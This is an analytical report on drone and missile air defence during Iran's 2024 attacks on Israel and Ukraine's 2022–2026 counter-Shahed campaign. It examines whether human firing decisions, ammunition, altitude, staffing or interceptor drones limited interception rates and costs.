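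Fighters that had run out of missiles were still useful because they could find drones for other aircraft with their radar. One F-15E crew stayed for another 10 to 15 minutes to guide fresh fighters toward the drones. After his formation had fired its last missile, Major George Welton of the 335th found more targets and passed them to two British Typhoons. The drones were so slow that crews could let some fly past and catch up with them later, or fall back toward Israel and set up another attack.

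Reloading the aircraft took longer than firing their missiles. Ground crews rearmed and refueled Causey's aircraft with its engines running and had it back in the air 31 minutes after landing, a record at the time, but it took off with only four missiles. While they were working, ballistic missiles and debris appeared overhead. The base ordered people into bunkers, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How USAF Fighters Kept Going Amid Chaos to Defend Israel* describes maintenance crews who stayed outside or came back out to get the last jets into the air. The 335th could not land and rearm as planned. Later, the operations center in Qatar ordered the squadron to stop launching aircraft to keep some ready in case Iran attacked again the next day.

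### Whether decisions or ammunition set the limit

An F-15E that fires eight missiles in 20 minutes takes two and a half minutes per shot. At the 335th's pace, it takes between five and six. These times include searching, getting into position, identifying the target, firing and checking the result. At these rates, 12 fighters with unlimited missiles could have fired once at each of 170 drones in about 35 to 80 minutes, assuming they could reach them all. The drones were in the air for hours, so ammunition and the time needed to reload limited the fighters more than the time per shot did. Software that made the decision to fire would mostly have made the aircraft run out of missiles sooner.

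Human judgment did prevent some attacks on drones. Late in the night, two F-15Es chased a few stray drones toward a city. One crew shot one down, but the formation then decided against a second attack that it could have made, because a miss could have killed people below. It passed the target to coalition fighters farther back. Coffey's order to stop dropping bombs also prevented attacks, though nothing suggests that more bombs would have hit.

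Decisions to fire would take longer over more populated areas. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites the events of 10 September 2025, when 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace and Dutch F-35s reportedly shot down three. It suggests that the fighters may not have stopped more because of the older radars on Poland's F-16s, stricter rules of engagement and nearby towns.

As fighters carry more ammunition, the crew's time could become the limit before the ammunition does. After April 2024, the US Air Force fitted F-15Es with laser-guided rockets that cost about as much as the drones they are fired at. An aircraft can carry 42 of these rockets and eight missiles, but the crew has to point a laser at the target for each rocket. At two and a half minutes per target, 50 shots would take more than two hours. Automatic tracking might speed that up while still letting a person choose the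 target.

### People and software against ballistic missiles

Defenders had minutes rather than hours to respond to ballistic missiles, but people still took part at several points. Satellites and ground radars gave the first warning. When a sensor registered a launch, an alarm sounded in a U.S. Space Force operations room, where an operator checked the missile's path and a second person confirmed it. Crews of about six worked on each track before passing the warning on. In April 2024 the alarms came so quickly that one officer remembered them running together.

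The Space Force afterward sped up this process without removing the people. It shortened the scripts operators followed, cut steps where data had been getting stuck, and trained crews on simulated barrages. An officer said warning times were much better when Iran attacked again in October 2024. The software had also improved, so the change in procedure may explain only part of the improvement.

The clearest account of who decides to fire is about Arrow. In Ohana's *'There are nights we'll never forget'*, soldiers from the Arrow battalion describe a control room with a commander and four interception officers on each shift. The system detects a missile and predicts where it will land. Political and military leaders decide in advance which areas to protect first, which interceptor to use and where to intercept, and they may revise these instructions every hour. One officer then decides when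 to fire, sometimes within seconds. The battalion commander adds that some missiles land because Israel has chosen not to defend the place they are heading for.

On the night of the April attack, dozens of people were at work in the control room, including senior commanders. Ohana does not make clear whether officers approved each interception separately or several at once. If 60 missiles arrived in one salvo, four officers shared them equally and each decision took ten seconds, each officer would need two and a half minutes. A ballistic missile from Iran flies for about ten minutes, but detection and the interceptor's flight take up part of that. Individual approval would then be possible but tight, and one approval for several missiles would leave much more time.

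Iron Dome relies on software at least as much. Its radar identifies the type of weapon, calculates where it is going and guides the interceptor, according to Calcalist's *99% interception success rate*. Soldiers staff the batteries under a national control center. David's Sling has its own sensors, launchers and remote control unit. Calcalist describes the equipment of both systems but not how their crews authorized fire that night.

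For the American weapons, too, Gordon reports what the Patriot and the destroyers shot down but not whether their crews approved each launch or let the system fire under preset rules. Weeks after the attack, the Washington Institute noted that the governments involved had not disclosed which systems stopped which weapons. The public account of April 2024 therefore shows that people controlled the fighters' shots and the Arrow launches, but not whether any ship or battery fired automatically.

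The level at which firing is approved can also vary widely within one army. An Israeli Patriot officer told Ynet about an earlier incident in which the battery detected a single unidentified aircraft after 23 years without an interception. The officer radioed the commander of the air force and got permission to fire. That may be sensible for one unknown aircraft in peacetime, but it could not work for 120 missiles ten minutes from impact, so Arrow's senior commanders set the priorities beforehand and let a junior officer decide when to fire.

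### The missiles that got through

By the next morning, Israel claimed that it and its partners had stopped 99% of the weapons, according to *Israel says Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles* (Federman and Gambrell, 2024). By Israel's account, no drone or cruise missile from Iran reached Israel, and only ballistic missiles got through. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel* counts four hits on Nevatim air base, in southern Israel. An American official said that at least nine missiles had struck Nevatim and a second air base, Ramon. The damage was minor and Nevatim kept operating, but shrapnel badly injured a seven-year-old girl.

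Whether the defense looks nearly perfect depends on which weapons are counted. The Washington Institute cites reports that almost half of Iran's ballistic missiles failed on their own, perhaps because of manufacturing faults or sabotage. The table uses the Israeli count of 320 weapons and shows the share that did not hit under each assumption.

| Weapons included | If four hit | If nine hit |
|---|---|---|
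| All 320 drones and missiles | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| 120 ballistic missiles launched | 96.7% | 92.5% |
| 60 ballistic missiles, if half of the 120 failed | 93.3% | 85.0% |

The last figure is close to Arrow's own success rate that night, which a former head of the program, identified only as R., puts at about 86% in Calcalist's *Star Wars became reality*. The match may be a coincidence, since he doesn't say how many missiles Arrow engaged. A failure rate near 50% among the Iranian missiles is hard to reconcile with Calcalist's earlier report that Israel intercepted more than 100 ballistic missiles. If about 60 failed, at most about 60 were left to intercept. The count of more than 100 probably includes missiles that broke up or fell short.

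The hits are weak evidence that Israel's crews had too many targets to decide on. Fighters and other defenses stopped the drones and cruise missiles before they entered the area where Israel was engaging ballistic missiles. Carter and Kagan conclude that the slower weapons therefore did not interfere with the missile defense. If they are right, Iran's planned combined saturation attack never took place over Israel. The missile crews faced a large ballistic salvo but did not have to distinguish it from drones.

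### What the night cost

Reem Aminoach, a former financial adviser to Israel's military chief, estimated that the defense cost 4 to 5 billion shekels, or about $1.1 to $1.3 billion at the time. The Modern War Institute expected the total to exceed $1.5 billion once interceptors, air-to-air missiles and fuel were counted. Both estimates appeared within days of the attack, and neither was based on a published list of what the defenders fired.

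The cost of Arrow alone depends on the price of each interceptor and the number fired. Aminoach used $3.5 million per interceptor, but the same Calcalist article also gives $1.5 million. According to the article, Arrow fires two interceptors at each target. If Israel fired two at each of 120 missiles, they would have cost $840 million at the higher price. If half of the missiles failed early and Israel fired only at the rest, the total would have been $180 million at the lower price. An estimate of more than a billion dollars is plausible only if Israel fired many expensive interceptors or if aircraft and allied weapons cost a lot.

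The fighters accounted for a smaller part of the cost. At the Washington Institute's prices of $500,000 to $1 million each, the first 88 missiles cost $44 million to $88 million. Even if each had destroyed a drone worth $20,000 to $50,000, the defenders would have spent 10 to 50 times as much as Iran did on those drones.

Iran's 170 drones cost a total of between $3.4 million and $8.5 million. Its missiles cost more, but Iran still spent less that night than the defenders did. The roughly 150 cruise and ballistic missiles would have had to cost about $7 million each for Iran's total to reach even $1.1 billion, and the Washington Institute describes the cruise missiles as about as cheap as the drones.

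These estimates leave out important burdens on the defenders. The United States had assembled its largest force in the region since the height of the campaign against Islamic State, and the destroyer USS Carney had been deployed for 200 days. Replacing interceptors takes time, which a dollar figure does not show. The estimates also leave out the losses that the defense prevented. Israel flies its F-35s from Nevatim, and ten of those aircraft cost about a billion dollars.

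### Whether the defense could work again

Critics who reject the April defense as a model for other countries argue that Iran gave its opponents time to prepare. The commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that Iran had deliberately limited the operation, and its foreign minister said that it had given neighboring countries 72 hours' notice. The Modern War Institute adds that Israel had spent 20 years preparing for such an attack, had hundreds of kilometers of other countries' airspace in front of it and could rely on American aircraft and money. Iran also did not try to jam Israel's radars or destroy its air defenses first.

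The warning helped, because the 335th's jets had been in the region for only 22 hours when they took off to meet the drones. An attack a day earlier would have met a much weaker American force. But an attack can be serious even when the defender has been warned. Carter and Kagan point out that Iran copied a mix of weapons that Russia had used effectively against Ukraine, which had stopped only about 16% of ballistic missiles in recent large strikes. They think Iran wanted to cause real damage while staying below the level that would provoke a massive response. Patel, whose organization had to stop the attack, called Iran's timing excellent. The number and timing of the missiles fit Carter and Kagan's view better than the idea that Iran meant all of them to fail.

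Iran's next attack, on 1 October 2024, consisted almost entirely of about 200 ballistic missiles, so it did not test the defense against drones. The main advantage of fighter aircraft in April, several hours in which to chase slow drones, no longer mattered. American ships fired about a dozen interceptors. The missile defense again limited the damage, although Iran fired more missiles than in April, and the attack reportedly killed one person.

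Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, starting a 12-day war. Repeated salvos made the number of interceptors more important than it had been in the one-night attack of April 2024. Ynet's *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’* reports a success rate above 99% for hundreds of missiles and drones "despite heavy losses". That rate is hard to reconcile with heavy losses unless easily stopped drones made up much of the total, as they had in April 2024. People still ran the missile defense. The Jerusalem Post describes headquarters staff, technicians and air defense soldiers working together in Arrow's interception center on every launch toward Israel. The American fighters now had guided rockets, which addressed the shortage of April 2024 more directly than faster decisions would have.

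The 2026 war, in which Iran attacked Israel again, strained the supply of interceptors even more. Iran also sent drones against Arab states just across the Gulf, where defenders had much less distance to find and chase them than the crews over Iraq had in April 2024.

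## Ukraine's defense with guns, jamming and missiles, 2022 to 2025

Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 lasted one night, and the defenders intercepted most of the drones far from their targets. Ukraine has had to stop Russian drones over its own territory night after night since autumn 2022. It assigned much of this work to small gun crews, each responsible for its own area. By 2025 Russia was launching nearly twenty times as many drones a month as in the first 15 months of the campaign. If slow human decisions limit a defense, the effect should be visible in Ukraine's results.

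### From dozens of drones to hundreds a night

Ukrainian forces shot down their first Shahed near Kupiansk, in the northeast, on 13 September 2022. Within a month Russia was mixing drones with missiles. On 10 October it launched 84 missiles and 24 drones at the power system, according to Terzi and Khomovska's history of the air campaign from the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defense research center. The weapons flew at different speeds and heights, which gave the defenders less time to assign targets to batteries.

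By late December 2023 Russia had launched 3,700 Shaheds, about 240 a month, and Ukraine had destroyed 2,900 of them, or 78%, according to air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat in Fakty's *They shoot down most of the Shahed* (2023). Launches began to rise steeply in the summer of 2024. Kyle Glen, a researcher who monitors the campaign, says in The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) that the monthly total rose from about 400 to 700, then 1,300, 2,000 and 2,500. In 2025 Russia launched 54,538 drones by Anokhin's count, with a peak of 6,297 in July.

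Many of these were decoys. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. VII* puts the share at around half in July 2025, while Anokhin estimates about 40% for the year. Ukrainian officials began publishing approximate numbers of strike drones only on 8 September, and Anokhin applies the same percentage to every earlier month. His figures therefore can't show whether the share changed between January and August.

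### Finding the drones

Ukrainian radars could detect a Shahed from more than 50 km away, and in calm weather its engine was audible from more than 20 km, according to the army guidelines *Combined Arms Units to Combat Iranian-Made Strike UAVs "Shahed-136" ("Geran-2")* (Taran, Kotlyarenko and colleagues, 2023). At 180 km/h, those distances give nearly 17 minutes of warning by radar and nearly 7 by ear. But the drones often followed highways and riverbeds, sometimes as low as 20 m, where hills and buildings hid them from radar.

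Microphones filled some of the gaps. The Sky Fortress network of phones on poles began to spread near the front in the winter of 2022 and feeds Virazh, Ukraine's national air-defense command network, according to Janes. A central computer combines the sound reports and sends each drone's route to the gun crews' tablets, as a US Air Force general explains in Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). UNITED24 Media counts 14,000 sensors at $400 to $1,000 each. At those prices, the whole network would have cost $5.6 million to $14 million, about as much as one to four Patriot missiles.

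So software did most of the detecting and tracking, and people completed the identification with a thermal camera or by ear. Soldiers interviewed for *Ukrainian mobile firing groups hunt for Russian Shaheds* (Kulish, 2025) said that a Shahed sounds heavier than a Gerbera, a light drone that Russia uses for reconnaissance and for finding routes past the guns.

The shared picture did not always reach the crews in time. A commander with the call sign Usach says in Frontliner's *The fight against Shaheds* that the warning often arrives when his crew can already hear the drone. Valerii Romanenko, an aviation expert quoted in the same article, blames the lack of a well-coordinated detection and warning system. He suggests putting a radar weighing about 30 kg on each truck.

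### Gun crews and the order to fire

A mobile fire group usually has four to eight people and a light vehicle carrying a heavy machine gun, a twin 23 mm cannon or shoulder-launched missiles. When the alarm sounds, it drives to a position near a road, river or bridge on the drones' likely route. Some groups are smaller. An air force spokesman quoted by RBC-Ukraine in November 2023 listed only a driver, a missile operator and a machine gunner.

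Taran and colleagues describe how three National Guard soldiers shot down a Shahed near the village of Trykhaty on 4 November 2022. The soldiers found it with a thermal camera, followed it with a searchlight and fired 120 machine-gun rounds from 300 m.

The guidelines also set out who gives the order to fire. At a fixed military site, a soldier who sees a drone reports it to the immediate commander. The gun crew takes its places, and when the drone comes into range, the platoon commander, with the permission of the head of the site, orders the crew to fire. The order can consist of just the name of a gun, a landmark and the word "destroy". Commanders also mark sectors where crews must not fire, and can fit stops to a gun so that it cannot swing toward a village.

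Mobile groups had more freedom, but within tighter boundaries, since commanders assigned their positions and areas of responsibility in advance. *Drones swarm Kyiv every night. These volunteers shoot them down* (O'Grady, Korolchuk and Morgunov, 2024) describes a 12-hour shift in December 2024 with seven volunteers and a machine gun from 1944 on a Kyiv rooftop. The volunteers followed the drones on a tablet, went to the gun when the siren sounded and heard one drone humming nearby in the fog. It never entered their firing zone, so they did not shoot. The slogan of Usach's crew translates as "Shoot down everything that flies." Although it is not a rule of engagement, it suggests that the crew decides for itself whether to fire on whatever comes within its zone.

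This is close to approving a group of targets in advance, except that the group is whatever hostile drones enter a particular zone. It also spreads the decisions among many people. In the capacity model, each new crew raises m, the number of people who share the targets, as long as the drones don't all cross the same zone.

### Cannon, jammers and missiles

Germany began sending the Gepard, an armored vehicle with two 35 mm cannon and its own radar, in July 2022. The radar finds and tracks the drone and the crew fires, so a Gepard can engage a drone that the acoustic network has missed. Terzi and Khomovska estimate that shooting down a drone takes 7 to 11 rounds at about $600 each, or $4,200 to $6,600 in total.

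Jamming requires no decision about individual drones, because a jammer affects everything in its area that relies on satellite navigation. Officers decide where and when to transmit, and give the jamming units a list of forbidden frequencies to protect Ukraine's own communications. One decision may therefore stop dozens of drones. On the night that O'Grady and colleagues describe, Russia launched 110 drones. Ukraine reported that it shot down 52 and that another 50 were lost to jamming.

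Ukraine tried to save its missiles for harder targets, using the Soviet-built Buk mainly against aircraft near the front and the longer-range S-300 to protect cities from cruise missiles. Russia makes the missiles for both systems, so Ukraine could replace those it fired only from old stocks and what other countries had left. Western systems arrived in small batches. In Ukrinform's *Enemy Shahed drones targeted mainly by mobile fire teams*, Ihnat said commanders relied on the gun crews because partners were delivering so few guided missiles. Fighters and helicopters also hunted drones, but this was dangerous, and Ukraine lost an F-16 during a Russian attack in August 2024. Public accounts give much less detail about who clears a missile launch or a pilot's shot than about the gun crews.

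The combination of guns, jamming and missiles worked very well for a while. On one night in November 2023, Ukraine claimed to have stopped 74 of 75 drones. Between August 2024 and February 2025, it reported stopping 94 to 97% of attacking drones, according to Re: Russia (2025).

### The fall in 2025

The table gives Anokhin's monthly counts for 2025. The last column is the number of interceptions divided by the number of launches.

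| Month | Launched | Hits | Reported stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,629 | 90 | 96.6% |
| February | 3,904 | 102 | 97.4% |
| March | 4,198 | 377 | 91.0% |
| April | 2,422 | 379 | 84.4% |
| May | 4,003 | 714 | 82.2% |
| June | 5,438 | 760 | 86.0% |
| July | 6,297 | 723 | 88.5% |
| August | 4,128 | 680 | 83.5% |
| September | 5,643 | 737 | 86.9% |
| October | 5,298 | 989 | 81.3% |
| November | 5,447 | 826 | 84.8% |
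| December | 5,131 | 886 | 82.7% |

Between February and October 2025, the share of drones that hit rose from 2.6% to 18.7%. Larger attacks do not explain the timing of this rise. Russia launched about 1,300 drones in September 2024 and three times as many in February 2025, yet the interception rate stayed high. The rate then fell by 13 percentage points between February and April, even though launches fell by 38%. July had the most launches of the year and the highest interception rate of any month after March.

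A smaller share of drones hit on the biggest nights. In the four massive combined attacks of December, Russia launched 2,272 drones and 172 hit, or 7.6%. On the rest of the month's nights, 714 of 2,859 hit, or 25%. Decoys explain little of this gap, since the rates for strike drones alone are 13.5% and 40%. The shorter flights to targets near the front probably explain more. Nightly totals also don't show local bursts, so some crews may still have faced more drones than they could handle.

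Large numbers of drones can wear down a defense over months without overwhelming it on any one night, and Anokhin considers this depletion the most important cause. It may well explain why the rate stayed low in the autumn, but it doesn't explain the spring well, when the rate fell most steeply and the attacks had temporarily become smaller.

Greater height fits the crews' accounts better. Shaheds long flew below 1 km, where mobile groups shot them down, according to 7th Air Assault Corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps' Area of Responsibility* (2025). By August 2025 the crew that Kulish visited was seeing them at 1,500 to 2,800 m, and sometimes at 3,000 m, while its 23 mm cannon could reach 2,500 m. For a drone flying straight over such a gun at 180 km/h, the time in range is

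t = 2 × √(2,500² − height²) / 50

with heights in meters and the drone's speed as 50 m/s. At 1,500 m the crew has 80 seconds, and at 2,400 m it has 28. Above 2,500 m it has none, however quickly anyone approves the shot. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* adds that the higher drones also exploit gaps in radar coverage.

Jamming was probably becoming less effective too. Russia fitted its drones with 16-element antennas, which can block signals from a jammer's direction. On the Kyiv volunteers' night, guns and other weapons shot down 52 of the 60 drones that jamming had not stopped, or 87%. If jamming had failed completely and the weapons had kept the same success rate against all 110 drones, the share stopped would have fallen from 93% to 87%. It would probably have fallen further, because the crews would have faced nearly twice as many drones.

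A shortage of missiles made both problems worse, because missiles were the main alternative against drones that flew too high for the guns. *Chart of the week* (Léry Moffat, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel who said that his command had too few missiles and radars and was losing radars every day.

There were also fewer trained people. In November 2024 Ukraine's leaders decided to add mobile groups in the regions under heaviest attack, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Staff meeting decides to increase number of mobile fire groups*. A few months later the military moved many of the groups' members to the Ground Forces. Hennadii Khazan, who heads an association of Ukrainian pilots, called this a cause of the weaker defense in Espreso's *'This move has consequences'* (2025), and another expert makes the same criticism in Euromaidan Press' *Zelenskyy publicly criticizes air defense*.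 The transfers fit the timing of the spring drop better than any other explanation, but neither critic says how many people moved. Military insiders quoted in Euromaidan Press' *There are no good hands anymore* also blame short training for some of the decline.

CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* attributes the higher hit rate to Russian adaptation, such as overlapping routes and staggered waves, rather than to failing defenses. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the loss of trained crews, though Russia could have adapted while Ukraine was losing them. The decline in interceptions was reversible. Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May 2026, more than in any month of 2025, and Ukraine intercepted about 95% of them according to The Kyiv Independent, or 91.5% according to Welsch's figures. Interceptor drones, most of them flown by people, accounted for much of the improvement.

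### Whether waiting for permission cost interceptions

The gun crews who spoke to Kulish and Frontliner complained about height, old guns, late warnings and exhaustion, but not about slow approval. Anokhin does not list it among the causes either. The platoon Kulish visited had fired often the night before and shot down few drones. One soldier estimated that, with luck, one shot in a hundred hits. A crew that fires often and misses would gain little from getting permission sooner.

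Terzi and Khomovska come closest to arguing that decision-making is what limits air defense. They judge an air defense by how many targets it can process in a short time without losing control of its priorities, and they recommend decentralized decisions because Russia attacks the communication links commanders use to assign targets. Ukraine's experience in 2022 supports their view. In March and April, it stopped only 20 to 30% of cruise missiles because its crews could not coordinate, even though some radars and launchers were intact. By June, with communications restored, it stopped 50 to 60%. Delay and confusion in command can clearly reduce interceptions, but Ukraine fixed this problem by reconnecting its people, without letting machines decide when to fire.

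Euromaidan Press' *Flash warns air defense crews not to wait for orders* reports that in 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defense minister, told crews to protect themselves without waiting for orders. Russian operators had begun steering Shaheds at gun positions by live video, sending one drone to draw the crew's fire and another to hit the crew. He advised crews to use camouflage, move often, keep a lookout and avoid firing carelessly, because firing reveals where they are.

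The lack of complaints is not conclusive, since armies rarely publish their rules of engagement and soldiers may not discuss them with reporters. The 2023 guidelines required the site head's permission to fire. If getting it took 20 seconds after the drone came into range, the crew would lose a quarter of its firing time against a drone at 1,500 m and most of it against one at 2,400 m. But a commander with several minutes of warning could give permission before the drone came into range.

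Most crews also had few targets to decide on. O'Grady and colleagues describe no shots by the Kyiv volunteers over 12 hours, on a night when 110 drones were in the air. Kulish's crew went to its gun after a warning that Shaheds would arrive in 40 minutes, but the drones flew to other areas. Better tracking or more mobile weapons might have helped these crews, but faster approval to fire would not have, because they were waiting in the wrong place.

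### What the defense cost and what Russia gained

Shooting down a drone with guns can cost very little in ammunition. The crew at Trykhaty fired 120 rounds, worth perhaps a few hundred dollars, and even a Gepard's shells cost much less than a $35,000 drone. Patriot missiles cost far more, but supply was a greater obstacle than price because American industry was making only about 600 of the PAC-3 type each year. Firing one at each of the 519 drones launched on the night of 26–27 December 2025 would have used up most of a year's production.

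Guns need many people instead. The seven Kyiv volunteers worked a combined 84 hours that night, and some went straight to their day jobs. The volunteers in their unit had received bonuses of about $550 over 2022 and 2023. Kulish's crew had stopped working two days on and two days off because there weren't enough soldiers. One man had been at his post for six days, and two people were doing a job meant for three.

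The drones that got through did serious harm, but hit counts alone do not measure it. Anokhin records 7,263 hits in 2025 but counts a hit on a power station the same as one on an empty field. On the night of the Kyiv shift, a Shahed struck an apartment building in Ternopil and killed at least one person. Strikes on the energy system that season left some cities without power for days. Interceptions could also cause damage, since debris sometimes fell on homes.

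Analysts disagree about whether this was a good return for Russia. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* calls the Shahed the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal, even with a hit rate below 10%, because it is cheap enough to launch almost daily. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* adds that the nightly attacks are meant to wear down civilian morale. One of the Kyiv volunteers saw the drones as a sign that Russia lacked the missiles to strike deep targets regularly. Ihnat said in Fakty that because gun crews were shooting down most of the Shaheds, Ukraine could build up its stock of missiles, the opposite of what Russia presumably intended.

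If each drone launched cost $35,000, Russia spent about $1.34 million per hit in February 2025 and $187,000 in October. These figures are too high, because decoys cost less, but they show how much Russia gained from the falling interception rate. It takes about ten Shahed hits to deliver as much explosive as one Iskander ballistic missile, which Terzi and Khomovska price at around $3 million. Ten hits cost $13.4 million in February and $1.9 million in October, so on this measure alone the Shahed was a worse buy in February than an Iskander that reached its target, but a better one by October.

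The comparison leaves out what the drones achieved without hitting anything. Ukraine reported stopping 47,275 drones in 2025, and most of them could still have used up ammunition, revealed a gun position or kept a crew awake.

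## Ukraine's interceptor drones, from pilots to partial automation

By the summer of 2025 many Shaheds flew too high for Ukraine's guns, and missiles were too scarce to use on them. Interceptor drones filled much of the gap. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology program, had opened a competition for them in April 2024. Brave1 wanted a drone that could engage targets flying at up to 150 km/h and 1,500 m, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026). The designs soon went well beyond that, and in August 2025 the army began using piloted interceptors on a large scale, as Varenikova reports in *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, a New York Times article published in Spanish.

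A piloted interceptor needs a trained person for every minute of its flight, so if human labor limits any kind of drone defense, it should limit this one. The tasks Ukraine has tried to automate also show which parts of the human's job were limiting the defense.

### A piloted interception

An interceptor crew has three or four people. The pilot flies the drone, the navigator follows the target on radar, a technician prepares the launch and an engineer fits the warhead. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026), each crew works in an assigned zone linked to a radar that shows the target's height as well as its position. Data from dozens of radars go to situation centers, where representatives of different units decide which weapons to send.

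The crew then waits, often for hours. A pilot named Oleh says in ArmyInform's *10 minutes to intercept* (2026) that his crew sat in a field at −7 to −11°C and launched when the Shahed was almost overhead. He had about ten minutes from takeoff to find and hit the Shahed.

Radar guides the interceptor close to the target, but the pilot has to find the target on camera. In Vibe 107.6's *Meet the underground squad with the lives of countless civilians*, a crew member warns the pilot that the Shahed has dropped to 360 m while the interceptor is still at 700 m. The crew searches the thermal image for the white dot produced by the heat of the Shahed's engine, and the pilot turns in behind it. The pilot tries to destroy the warhead in the Shahed's nose, either by ramming it or by setting off the interceptor's charge alongside, because a Shahed that only loses control can still fall and explode on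 the ground.

Many of these interceptors are quadcopters. One of the best known, the Sting, flies at up to 315 km/h and can reach targets 25 km away, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s 5th Assault Brigade Trades $2,000 Sting Drones For $50,000 Russian Shaheds* (2026). At top speed, it gains on a Shahed flying at 180 km/h by only 135 km/h. If it ends up 2 km behind the target, catching up takes 53 seconds and nearly 5 km of flight. From 5 km behind, it takes more than two minutes and nearly 12 km. Because this speed advantage is so small, minor errors in predicting a Shahed's path can cause a miss, according to Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* (2026). The same errors matter less for an air-defense missile, which is much faster.

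Russia has made Shaheds harder to find and intercept. The commander of an interceptor company, who uses the call sign Varshava, told Ukrainska Pravda that they now sometimes fly as low as 100 m, where trees and hills hide them from radar. Some carry a rear-facing camera and turn away when it detects an interceptor. But flying low brings them back within range of machine guns, and Varshava wants gun crews along the parts of the route where they do this.

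Approving a target would take only 2.5% of a ten-minute flight, at the 15 seconds assumed in the capacity model. Some evidence suggests that decisions higher up were slower. Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026) lists a rigid hierarchy that delayed decisions among the causes of the poor results in 2025, along with a lack of radars and training. It does not give the length of the delays. If several officers had to agree before a crew could launch, letting one of them decide would save most of that time.

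### Success rates and the cost of a kill

Ukraine's top general at the time, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that interceptors flew 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and brought down more than 1,500 drones, a success rate of about 24% per sortie. Other claims are much higher. Ukrainian officials have put the rate at just over 60%, and Litnarovych's *Ukrainian Interceptor Drones Tear Through Russian Shahed Swarms With 95% Kill Rate* reports a single pilot's account.

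These rates may differ because they measure different things. Ukrainska Pravda mentions a unit that flew the same interceptor 50 times, finding no target and landing it each time. A success rate per sortie would include those flights as 50 failures, while a rate per attack would exclude them.

The average cost of the interceptors used for each kill, if every unsuccessful sortie loses the drone, is

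cost per kill = price of one interceptor / success rate

The cheapest interceptors cost about $1,000, according to The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*, and a Sting costs $2,000 to $2,500. More automated models cost up to about $4,000.

| Price of one interceptor | 95% success | 60% success | 24% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,050 | $1,670 | $4,200 |
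| $2,000 | $2,110 | $3,330 | $8,400 |
| $4,000 | $4,210 | $6,670 | $16,800 |

Even $16,800 is less than the lowest estimate for a Shahed, $20,000. The figures in the last column are too high for winged interceptors that can land and fly again. They are more accurate for quadcopters, which often lack the battery for a second attempt and are dangerous to land with a live charge. None of the figures includes radars, vehicles or pay. A crew of four on a ten-hour shift works 40 person-hours even if no Shahed comes near.

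Manufacturers' claims need the same check. Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting, says that one crew made 120 interceptions in 36 hours on 13–14 May 2026, or one every 18 minutes. At February's success rate, the crew would have needed about 500 flights, or one every four minutes. Either the crew had a far higher success rate than average, or several pilots flew under one crew's name.

### Pilots are harder to find than drones

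SkyFall, which makes the P1-Sun interceptor, told Varenikova that it alone can build 50,000 interceptors a month and that training enough good pilots is harder. The air force colonel quoted by Romanenko also said that staffing was a problem and production was not, and asked gamers and IT specialists to join. Ukrainska Pravda's *Downing Shaheds as a hobby* (2025) describes soldiers from a front-line unit who hunted Shaheds when they were supposed to be resting.

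Pilots are scarce because the training is hard to pass. Bower and Martire (2026), two American soldiers who took the P1-Sun course in Ukraine, describe a group of 30 to 40 students in *Interceptor Training and Employment*. The students had already finished three weeks of training on another drone, but nearly half failed the entry test, an obstacle course that allowed two attempts and no warm-up. Those who passed spent four days assembling the system and flying loops of about 10 km, taking turns as pilot and navigator. Some then failed at the final stage, a written exam and a test flight.

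A few good units make a large share of the interceptions. The Nemesis brigade shot down 276 Shaheds in January 2026, a record for any unit and almost a quarter of all those that interceptor drones reportedly destroyed that month. Its Darknode battalion had shot down more than 2,000 Shahed-type drones by then, according to Kyiv Post's *Interview With Darknode UAV Interceptor* (2026).

Even with more pilots, only six to eight interceptors could fly in one area before their video signals began to interfere badly with each other, according to Bower and Martire. With eight in the air and ten minutes per flight, an area could support 48 flights an hour, and at February's success rate those flights would bring down about 11 drones. One person could approve eight targets in two minutes, so radio interference would limit the number of flights long before human approval did.

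Bad weather further reduces the number of useful flights. Varshava says all drones are sensitive to it. He wants an all-weather interceptor before anyone automates interception, even if it has to be piloted at first. He also wants enough crews to cover most of the directions from which Russian drones approach.

Remote control can let existing pilots defend more places. On 24 March 2026, pilots at a distant command post used a Litavr interceptor to shoot down a Shahed, according to an official quoted by UNITED24 Media (2026). By April a pilot had shot down two from 500 km away, Litnarovych reports. Unlike a gun crew waiting in the wrong place, a remote pilot can switch to whichever launch site the drones are approaching. Someone still has to prepare and arm the interceptors there.

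### What the interceptors achieved in early 2026

By the end of winter, interceptor drones accounted for about 30% of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed. DroneXL (2026), citing The Economist, gives a much higher share for January, 70% of the 1,704 Shaheds destroyed. The two figures are roughly consistent if the 30% is a share of all drones stopped. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* (Welsch, 2026) gives a January total of about 3,690, including decoys and drones lost to jamming, and 70% of the Shaheds is 1,193 drones, or 32% of that total. For February, Syrskyi's figure of 1,500 kills gives a similar share, 34% of the 4,400 drones stopped.

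Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that Ukraine stopped 5,833 of 6,463 drones in March, or 90.25% (*Ukraine’s air defense intercepted over 90% of drones in March*, 2026). That figure covers all defenses, including aircraft, missiles, guns and jamming. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) puts the rise in interceptor sorties that month at nearly 55%, which implies about 9,800 sorties. If one sortie in 4.2 still succeeded, interceptors brought down about 2,300 drones. That would be about 40% of all the drones stopped, if every drone the interceptors brought down was a long-range attack drone or decoy.

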